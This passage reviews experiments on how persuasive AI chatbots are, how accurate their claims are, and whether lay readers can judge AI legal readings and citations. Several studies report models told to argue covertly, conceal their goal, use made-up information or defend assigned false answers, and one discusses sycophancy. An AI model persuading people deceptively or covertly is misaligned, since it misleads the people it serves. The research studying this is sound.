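The experiments don't show why accuracy falls. One plausible reason is that a model runs out of solid evidence for its side but has to keep arguing.

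Training had similar effects. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade most, and the chatbot sent that one. On models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points of persuasion and cut accuracy by 12.5 points. But training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

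This pattern could mean that false claims are especially convincing, or that they are a side effect of making more claims. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

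False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. Experiments a year later pointed the same way, and also found that listeners could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) randomly matched participants with an AI or a human for a text conversation, without telling them which. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade with information. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had time to research them.

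| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, and no individual human was more persuasive than the average AI. Among listeners who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their gain of about one point could be due to chance.

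The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI text. In a public argument, a person can paste in 300 words from a chatbot without having to type them.

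In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the issues again. The effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The overall gap was 0.02 standard deviations. Because this gap only compares AI with humans, its small size does not imply that neither persuaded anyone.

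Differences between the review's studies and the 2026 experiments probably explain why their results disagree. Seven of the review's 12 comparisons used a single written message, and the AI in all seven was GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A human who writes one message has time to think and can make it as long as the AI's, so speed gives the AI no advantage. The review's search also ended in May 2025, and its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The slowed-down AI tied with debaters, which fits this explanation because it reproduced the review's result with newer models.

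The review can't confirm the explanation. Its results varied widely, but when Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the format and the subject separately, none of them explained the variation to a statistically significant degree. Together, they explained 82% of it, but with only 12 comparisons, a good fit can easily arise by chance.

A quoted chatbot answer is a single written message. It may therefore persuade no better than a competent person's comment of the same length.

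### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

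Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21-point effect looks much bigger than the effects above because it counts people who changed sides. On the study's five-point scale, the open conversation moved the average person by 0.49 points, or about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

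The covert version failed partly because participants rarely encountered its arguments. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the home page. But lack of exposure can't be the whole reason, because people who did see the covert arguments moved by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, and those who saw more of them moved no further. A typical covert mention was 54 words long in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

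Timing may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended. The covert argument's estimated effect was about three times the average among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to make it in the 24 hours before the final survey, though these people chose their own conversations and may have differed in other ways. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

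When someone posts a chatbot's reading in a dispute, readers are already following the argument and the answer addresses exactly what they disagree on, so the poster doesn't have to find an opening as a covert chatbot does. But like the covert chatbot's arguments, the posted reading has the weakness of being brief.

### Detail, confidence and explanations

Current chatbots write about the law in a detailed, measured and professional style, whether or not they are right. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how detail and confidence affect people's beliefs. They asked 304 Americans to rate 24 statements each, half of them factual and half opinions, from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in detail (the number of facts, statistics and named sources) and in confidence, from hedged ("might", "possibly") to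 certain ("clearly", "without a doubt").

Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also moved people's ratings, but were less likely to make them switch sides. In a surprising number of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position. Often they had misunderstood which side it was on, and this was more common when the AI sounded unsure.

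The experiment presented facts, statistics and sources together, so it can't show which of them persuaded people, though other experiments isolate the effect of citations. It also doesn't show whether people were right to change their beliefs.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Danry and colleagues, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), studied AI systems that call a false headline true, or a true one false, and give a reason. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, these misleading explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, raising belief in false information and lowering belief in true information. A posted legal reading almost always comes with reasons, such as a section number and an account of how it applies, and readers tend to take reasons as a sign of quality.

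Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured more directly how well people tell good AI predictions from bad ones. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income, with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. With explanations, people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling good predictions from bad, but this result came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

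*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found a similar problem with news headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts did not get better at judging headlines overall. When it wrongly called a true headline false, they believed the headline less.

### Whether it helps to know that an AI wrote it

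Many people who quote a chatbot say so, as Steger did. Some older studies suggest that readers discount a message if they know an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages by GPT-3 more when they knew the source.

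Those studies mostly asked people what they thought of a message, but experiments that measure whether people's views change have had different results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, but support rose by about the same amount in all three groups, 9.7 points on average. Every group read a message, so some of that rise might have happened without one, but that wouldn't affect the comparison between labels. However, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

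Labels did not reduce persuasion in live conversations either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label of the kind the EU designed for its AI Act. The label added little information because 98% to 99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

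A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. That cut the effect to 6.3 points. People in this group talked to the chatbot slightly longer than the others, but argued back more and found it more manipulative. All three groups knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the drop came from seeing the specific instructions, although the experiment can't show which part of them mattered.

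This is a good argument for Judge Newsom's recommendation to publish the prompt along with the answer. A reader who sees "Write an argument that the council broke the Open Meetings Act" above a chatbot's answer gets the kind of information that halved the effect here. A reader who sees only "ChatGPT says" learns no more than participants learned from the AI label.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Labels that warned of sycophancy made people see the AI as less objective, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

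### Corrections that work by supplying facts

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had considered almost immune to evidence. According to Velez and colleagues, the average reduction across nine such trials is 0.45 standard deviations.

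Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why AI arguments reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Each of 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. An AI restated the theory in one sentence, and the person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the AI argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told people the AI's goal, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The AI reduced belief in all these versions. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

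Two of these results seem to conflict with experiments on political opinions, where longer replies persuaded more and knowing the AI's instructions halved its effect. The difference in subject may explain both conflicts. A person who believes in a conspiracy theory for a particular reason can be persuaded by one good answer to that reason, regardless of why the AI gave it. Policy questions involve many considerations, so a longer list may persuade more, and people may care more about who chose the items. Also, the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed included an order to conceal the goal, which probably alarmed people more than a simple notice would.

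As in the conspiracy case, one fact can settle a dispute about what a statute says. In the dispute over the AI Act's start date, a single message citing the amended Article 113(c) might be more persuasive than a long conversation.

But an AI's ability to correct people depends on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. People were not inherently harder to mislead than to inform. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect on people the AI had misled.

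In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 for a control group. A chatbot that is right most of the time can improve its readers' beliefs on average, even if they can't recognise its mistakes. Accuracy requirements on the model therefore seem to protect people better than their own judgement does.

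### When someone else quotes the chatbot

No published experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot's reading of a law, quoted by one party to a public legal dispute, and measured how much they believed the claim before and after. The closest match comes from X, where users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post in a public thread. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed such fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

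On 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports a later comparison on 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. So on contested posts, a chatbot can agree with professionals nearly as often as they agree with one another and still differ from any given professional about four times in ten.

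Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A general "AI" label may change little, as in the experiments above, but naming a product that readers associate with one political side can change how they respond.

The effect of a single written message, about 7 points in the largest study and zero in another, is probably a better guide to how much a quoted reading of a law persuades than the effect of a conversation. Legal answers tend to be full of checkable claims, such as section numbers, dates and exceptions, and the number of claims seems to sway readers more than the claims' accuracy does. The effects fade quickly, but that probably matters less here because a council vote or a deadline may be days away.

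These experiments also leave out other features of a real dispute. The person who posts the reading may be a neighbour whom readers trust or dislike, while the experiments used strangers. An opponent can reply with the provision that the chatbot missed, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that such a correction can undo the damage if somebody posts it and the same readers see it. Readers may also treat legal advice differently from the political arguments tested in other experiments.

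We can learn little from the average effect alone, as the earlier arithmetic on selected answers shows. In that example, a reader should move by 40 points after an answer to one neutral question, but by only 2 after an answer picked from five loaded attempts. A reader who moved 7 points in each case would believe the honest reading much too little and the loaded one too much. The comparison is rough because agreement with a policy is not the same as a probability.

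## Whether lay readers can tell good legal advice from bad

People may react differently to a paragraph about their legal rights than to one about tax policy, because they expect law to be technical and often have little idea of the answer beforehand. A few experiments have tested which legal advice lay people prefer and how warnings affect their trust. But no published experiment seems to have given lay readers right and wrong legal answers and measured how much they believed each. The closest evidence comes from questions about science and general knowledge, so applying it to law is an inference.

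### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 288 UK residents. They wrote 18 short problems on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real questions from a British legal advice forum on Reddit. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered each in one paragraph. Three UK lawyers, each a specialist in one of the areas, answered the same problems without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

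In the first experiment, 100 people read all 18 problems, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of the participants saw labels saying who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

| Experiment | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
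|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people preferred ChatGPT's advice in both experiments, but the gap in the second was only about half as large. When the source was labelled, the gap shrank enough that it could easily be chance, mostly because the lawyers' answers scored higher. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that participants felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence that labels matter is weak, since it comes from comparing two groups of 50.

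Every average in the table is close to 7 out of 9, so people felt fairly confident about acting on almost any advice they saw. That may matter more than a half-point gap.

In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely it was that an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, a reader had a 59% chance of ranking them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers call this ability discrimination, but it differs from believing right answers more than wrong ones. They did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the first two experiments measured only preference.

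So whether that preference was a mistake depends on how good the answers were. In one problem, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. That section is real but covers agreements in which developers promise a council things such as affordable housing. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were free to build.

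Each participant saw only one answer per problem, so nobody could compare the two. Readers of a posted chatbot answer also have nothing to compare it with unless someone replies with a better one.

### Harder to read but preferred

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues measured difficulty with the Lix score, which adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words longer than six letters. ChatGPT averaged 72 (very difficult) and the lawyers 57 (difficult).

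The researchers suggest that participants may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. They did not test this, and they left length and difficulty unchanged to keep the answers realistic. A test would need to compare easy and difficult versions of the same advice.

Certainty may be another reason. In one problem, the user's father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", but no statute has that name. The lawyer first expressed doubt about the facts, then presumed that the user meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and advised on that basis. ChatGPT accepted the name and described the section as an offence of obstructing the road. Its answer seems to fit the question better because it repeats the user's mistake.

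Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". These phrases may have raised ChatGPT's scores in the first two experiments among people who did not know the source. The researchers removed them for the third.

Other studies suggest that a formal style can hide errors, even from experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 paper, reports on AI models that attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. According to the paper, none of them wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. Some cited statutes that do not exist, and others applied real provisions to points they do not govern. Yet at first glance the judgments looked formally correct, even to the jury. Lay readers are less likely to read twice, so they would probably find the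 errors harder to see. The Open University tested chatbots on everyday legal questions and found most of the advice on family and employment problems incorrect or misleading, but well written enough to seem convincing.

A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help readers much either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI, which they used through WhatsApp, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases. Perplexity did so in nine and ChatGPT in four. The instructions to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict probably raised the confidence scores, but people who want to win an argument also ask for definite answers.

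### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbot companies usually show a short warning near the chat window, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, tested whether such warnings affect trust in legal advice. Of the more than 900 participants, 21% had already asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them had found the advice credible and acted on it.

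The experiment had five groups of participants. One group saw no message, three groups each saw a different warning (weak, medium or strong), and the fifth saw a marketing claim based on OpenAI's statements about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. Participants then read a legal scenario, said what they would do, asked a built-in chatbot for advice and rated that advice.

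Neither the warnings nor the marketing claim had a significant effect on trust. Stronger warnings may have helped a little, but the result was inconclusive. With about 180 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so it is better evidence against a large effect of warnings than against any effect. It also has the usual limits of a student thesis, and other researchers have not repeated it.

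Two other experiments also found that warnings had little effect, although neither used legal questions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that sycophancy labels lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and left people who had discussed a personal conflict with the AI just as convinced that they were in the right. A plain banner ("This chatbot is AI, not human") had no detectable effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it relied on self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young, well-educated people and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers.

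Even if a general warning made readers more skeptical, it might not help them tell correct readings of the law from incorrect ones. It applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another and could lower belief in both kinds by the same amount.

People who use a chatbot for a legal problem often have other help too. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for it. That is about 7% of the whole sample, well below Princeton's 21%, which covers any past use, not only recent disputes. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they had used 3.7 sources of help. They were less likely than other people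 in a dispute to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey did not assess the chatbots' answers or whether the other sources corrected them.

### Questions with planted errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can detect answers known to be wrong. It used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. In the first of its four experiments, 123 American undergraduates answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had been told to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

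Participants were warned that the adviser might be wrong and told to think critically. On the last question, where the AI always disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that people were more likely to believe true answers. Their average confidence on this question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

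Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only among people who were very confident in their first answer. They found no advantage when participants saw a one-line message with the AI's answer instead of talking to the AI. A quoted legal reading is more like that message than a conversation, though it usually comes with reasons.

Participants' initial answers to these hard questions were right about half the time, so they had little knowledge to use against a false argument. Lay readers of a statute are often in a similar position. But the AI in this experiment was told which answer to argue for, and the mistakes of a chatbot that misreads a law may be easier or harder to spot.

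Unlike those students, many readers can look things up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They still accepted wrong answers. Some checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the particular answer.

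People who consulted a second AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This may be because the people who asked a second AI differed in other ways. The correct answer to one question changed from Suriname to Guyana soon after the experiment, so anyone who checked it later would have found that the researchers' answer was wrong. Much the same happened with the start date of the AI Act's high-risk duties.

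### Solving problems with and without a chatbot

A chatbot can also affect whether people admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked people six difficult questions about films and let some of them consult a language model that tended to make up answers to them. Everyone could decline to answer.

According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without the AI were right 27% of the time and admitted they didn't know 44% of the time. With the AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 16% and 8%. The researchers chose a model that was usually wrong, so the result shows how much a chatbot can harm people's judgment on questions it gets wrong, not that chatbots make people less accurate in general. People seldom know in advance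 which questions a chatbot will get wrong.

Medicine is a closer parallel to law. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI. Those who had the AI checked other sources less and were less accurate. Searching the web reduced their blind agreement with the AI, but they still did worse than people who had no AI.

A comparable experiment on law would give lay people a real problem, such as the 30-day appeal deadline, and compare those using a chatbot with those using only a search engine. The result would depend on how often the chatbot was right, and people might well do better with one on questions that current chatbots usually answer correctly.

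### Missing exceptions

Unlike a wrong answer to the film questions, a wrong legal answer can consist entirely of true sentences. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of language models on Chinese law, found that wrong answers to real cases were fluent and cited plausible rules, but the rule was too broad, a condition was missing, or the model had added facts. In one case, models were asked whether a court was right to refuse a second expert appraisal, and they supported the refusal with details of the appraisal that were not in the record.

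Two practising Chinese lawyers independently scored 280 of the answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.68 on whether the citations were relevant, but 0.56 on whether the answer had identified the constraints in the case and on whether its argument was valid. If lawyers find relevance easier to judge than the argument itself, lay readers probably do too, and a relevant citation may reassure them too much.

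To notice a missing exception, readers have to know which facts could trigger it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Chinese students showed that lay people are poor at identifying such facts even when they tell the story themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a similar study in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts in a mock online court. The lay writers were worse at reporting legally relevant details and sometimes included them without a clear purpose. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower on average, though some lay people did well and some lawyers did badly. Both studies tested writing, so we can only infer that the same people would miss the same facts when reading a chatbot's answer.

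### Learning from mistakes

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four questions, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded fewer of the participants it disagreed with, falling from 56% to 35%, while one that was always right persuaded more, rising from 80% to 95%. But on the fifth question, which participants had been unsure about, the assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 61% of them.

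People learned less when they were not shown the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people who received this feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, people followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

Legal disputes seldom provide such feedback. A council that meets behind closed doors may never be sued, and if someone misses an appeal deadline because of a chatbot's answer, the people who read that answer online are unlikely to hear about it. Even when a case reaches court, the parties may settle, or the court may decide it on the evidence without addressing the chatbot's reading of the law.

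Fabricated citations are an exception because they are easy to expose. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The experience may have taught students to check, or students who check more may find more fabrications. Either way, learning to confirm that a cited case exists does not teach people to look for legal exceptions that the chatbot left out.

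### Showing readers the text

Readers might do better with the underlying text than with a chatbot's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how well people could check AI-generated answers with known errors against a source document. Some got the full document, others got passages found by keyword search, and others got an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. The AI explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. There were signs that long answers made this worse.

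*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for fact-checking, on claims where the AI assistant had low confidence in its verdict. When people saw only the evidence the assistant had gathered, alongside search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims it had judged correctly. Their accuracy did not fall on claims it had judged wrongly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Other forms of help raised accuracy when the assistant was right but lowered it when it was wrong.

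This suggests that someone who posts a chatbot's reading of a law would help readers more by quoting the statute than by adding the chatbot's explanation. However, neither experiment used legal text, and the quoted passage has to be the right one, as the Article 113 example showed.

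## Experiments on citations: what a source adds to belief

A citation can make a chatbot's answer more convincing even if nobody opens it, because it suggests that some authority backs the claim. It also lets readers check the claim, which should lower their belief if the source doesn't support it. Answers with citations may also be better, since models that search for sources do far better on legal questions than models that answer from memory. An experiment can separate these effects by changing only the citations, which the experiment on detail and confidence described above did not do.

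### Citations that nobody opens

Before chatbots existed, citations already raised belief slightly. In six experiments published in 2017, the psychologists Putnam and Phelps showed people true and false trivia claims, some with a citation in the text, and asked how likely each claim was to be true. People rated claims with a citation as more likely to be true by about 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 threshold for a small effect.

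Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. Each of 303 people typed ten of their own questions into a website, which passed them to GPT-4 and cut its answers to three sentences. For some participants, the site then searched Google for pages related to the answer and attached the top result, or the top five, as numbered links. For others, it attached links from earlier participants' questions. GPT-4 had already written the answers, so the links could not have improved them.

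On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so the four extra citations added little or nothing. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random. A gain of 0.13 is weak support for that, since both of the estimates behind it have a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain, because participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it, and they did that for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. In the other 90% of cases a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so its irrelevance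 can't have put anyone off. The groups probably differed partly by chance, and the analysis makes such differences look more certain than they are by treating each person's ten ratings as independent. The effect of an unopened citation here was probably between 0.1 and 0.4 points out of ten.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives firmer evidence from a much larger experiment. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same answers without links. For those who saw links, the researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.

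Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid links. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It was clear for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may have firmer views on some of those subjects, or the experiment may have had too few answers on each to detect a small effect. Most people have no firm view on what a particular section of a statute says, so legal citations may affect trust more like the links on police oversight than those on gun control. Li and Aral did not test this.

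### Do people prefer more citations?

People who use chatbots for their own questions also seem to like citations, even irrelevant ones. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for the better one. Across more than 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. In their statistical model, the number of irrelevant citations was linked to winning almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero means no link). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant link with winning.

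These are correlations. Answers with many citations may come from chatbots that search more widely, and users may prefer those chatbots for other reasons. Still, if users had been checking citations, irrelevant ones should have counted for much less than supporting ones. Many irrelevant citations would also have been hard to spot. The researchers found cases where the model cited a loosely related page or drew an inference slightly beyond what the page said.

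Experts who can open the sources respond to citations differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, whose users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from that site, judged by 102 researchers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citation count exceeded its rival's, and rose by 1.8 points when it drew on more varied sources. In a set of 169 comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

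Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the two sites differ in their users, their questions and probably how seriously people took the task. But a lawyer who sees a string of section numbers probably reacts more like the researchers on SciArena, while most people following a neighbourhood dispute probably react more like the users of Search Arena.

Hou and colleagues also asked four language models to judge the same answers. The models could not open the sources, yet the same increase in citation variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Developers often use models' judgments in place of human ones when they train chatbots, so they may be rewarding answers that merely look well sourced.

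### Who checks, and why they trust less

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't show that checking lowered their trust, though it might have done so by exposing weak answers. Low trust may instead have caused the checking, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. The researchers started from the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. Some people may also check more and give lower ratings whatever the answer says.

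Participants also counted as "checking" a citation if they only moved the mouse over its number, which displayed a web address, without reading the page. After participants uncovered a random citation, their trust in the next few answers did not fall, which is evidence against a strong causal effect. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to check citations.

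Few people open a chatbot's sources unprompted. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. The rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the most engagement, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references the researchers had scored poorly. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and the versions date from July 2025, but the students rarely opened a source even though they had been asked to assess accuracy.

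In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot. The students trusted answers more when they had citations, but the citations didn't make them feel a need to check. Those who did check often used the same sources as the chatbot. That is a poor way to check a legal reading if the source is out of date, as some pages on the AI Act's start date are.

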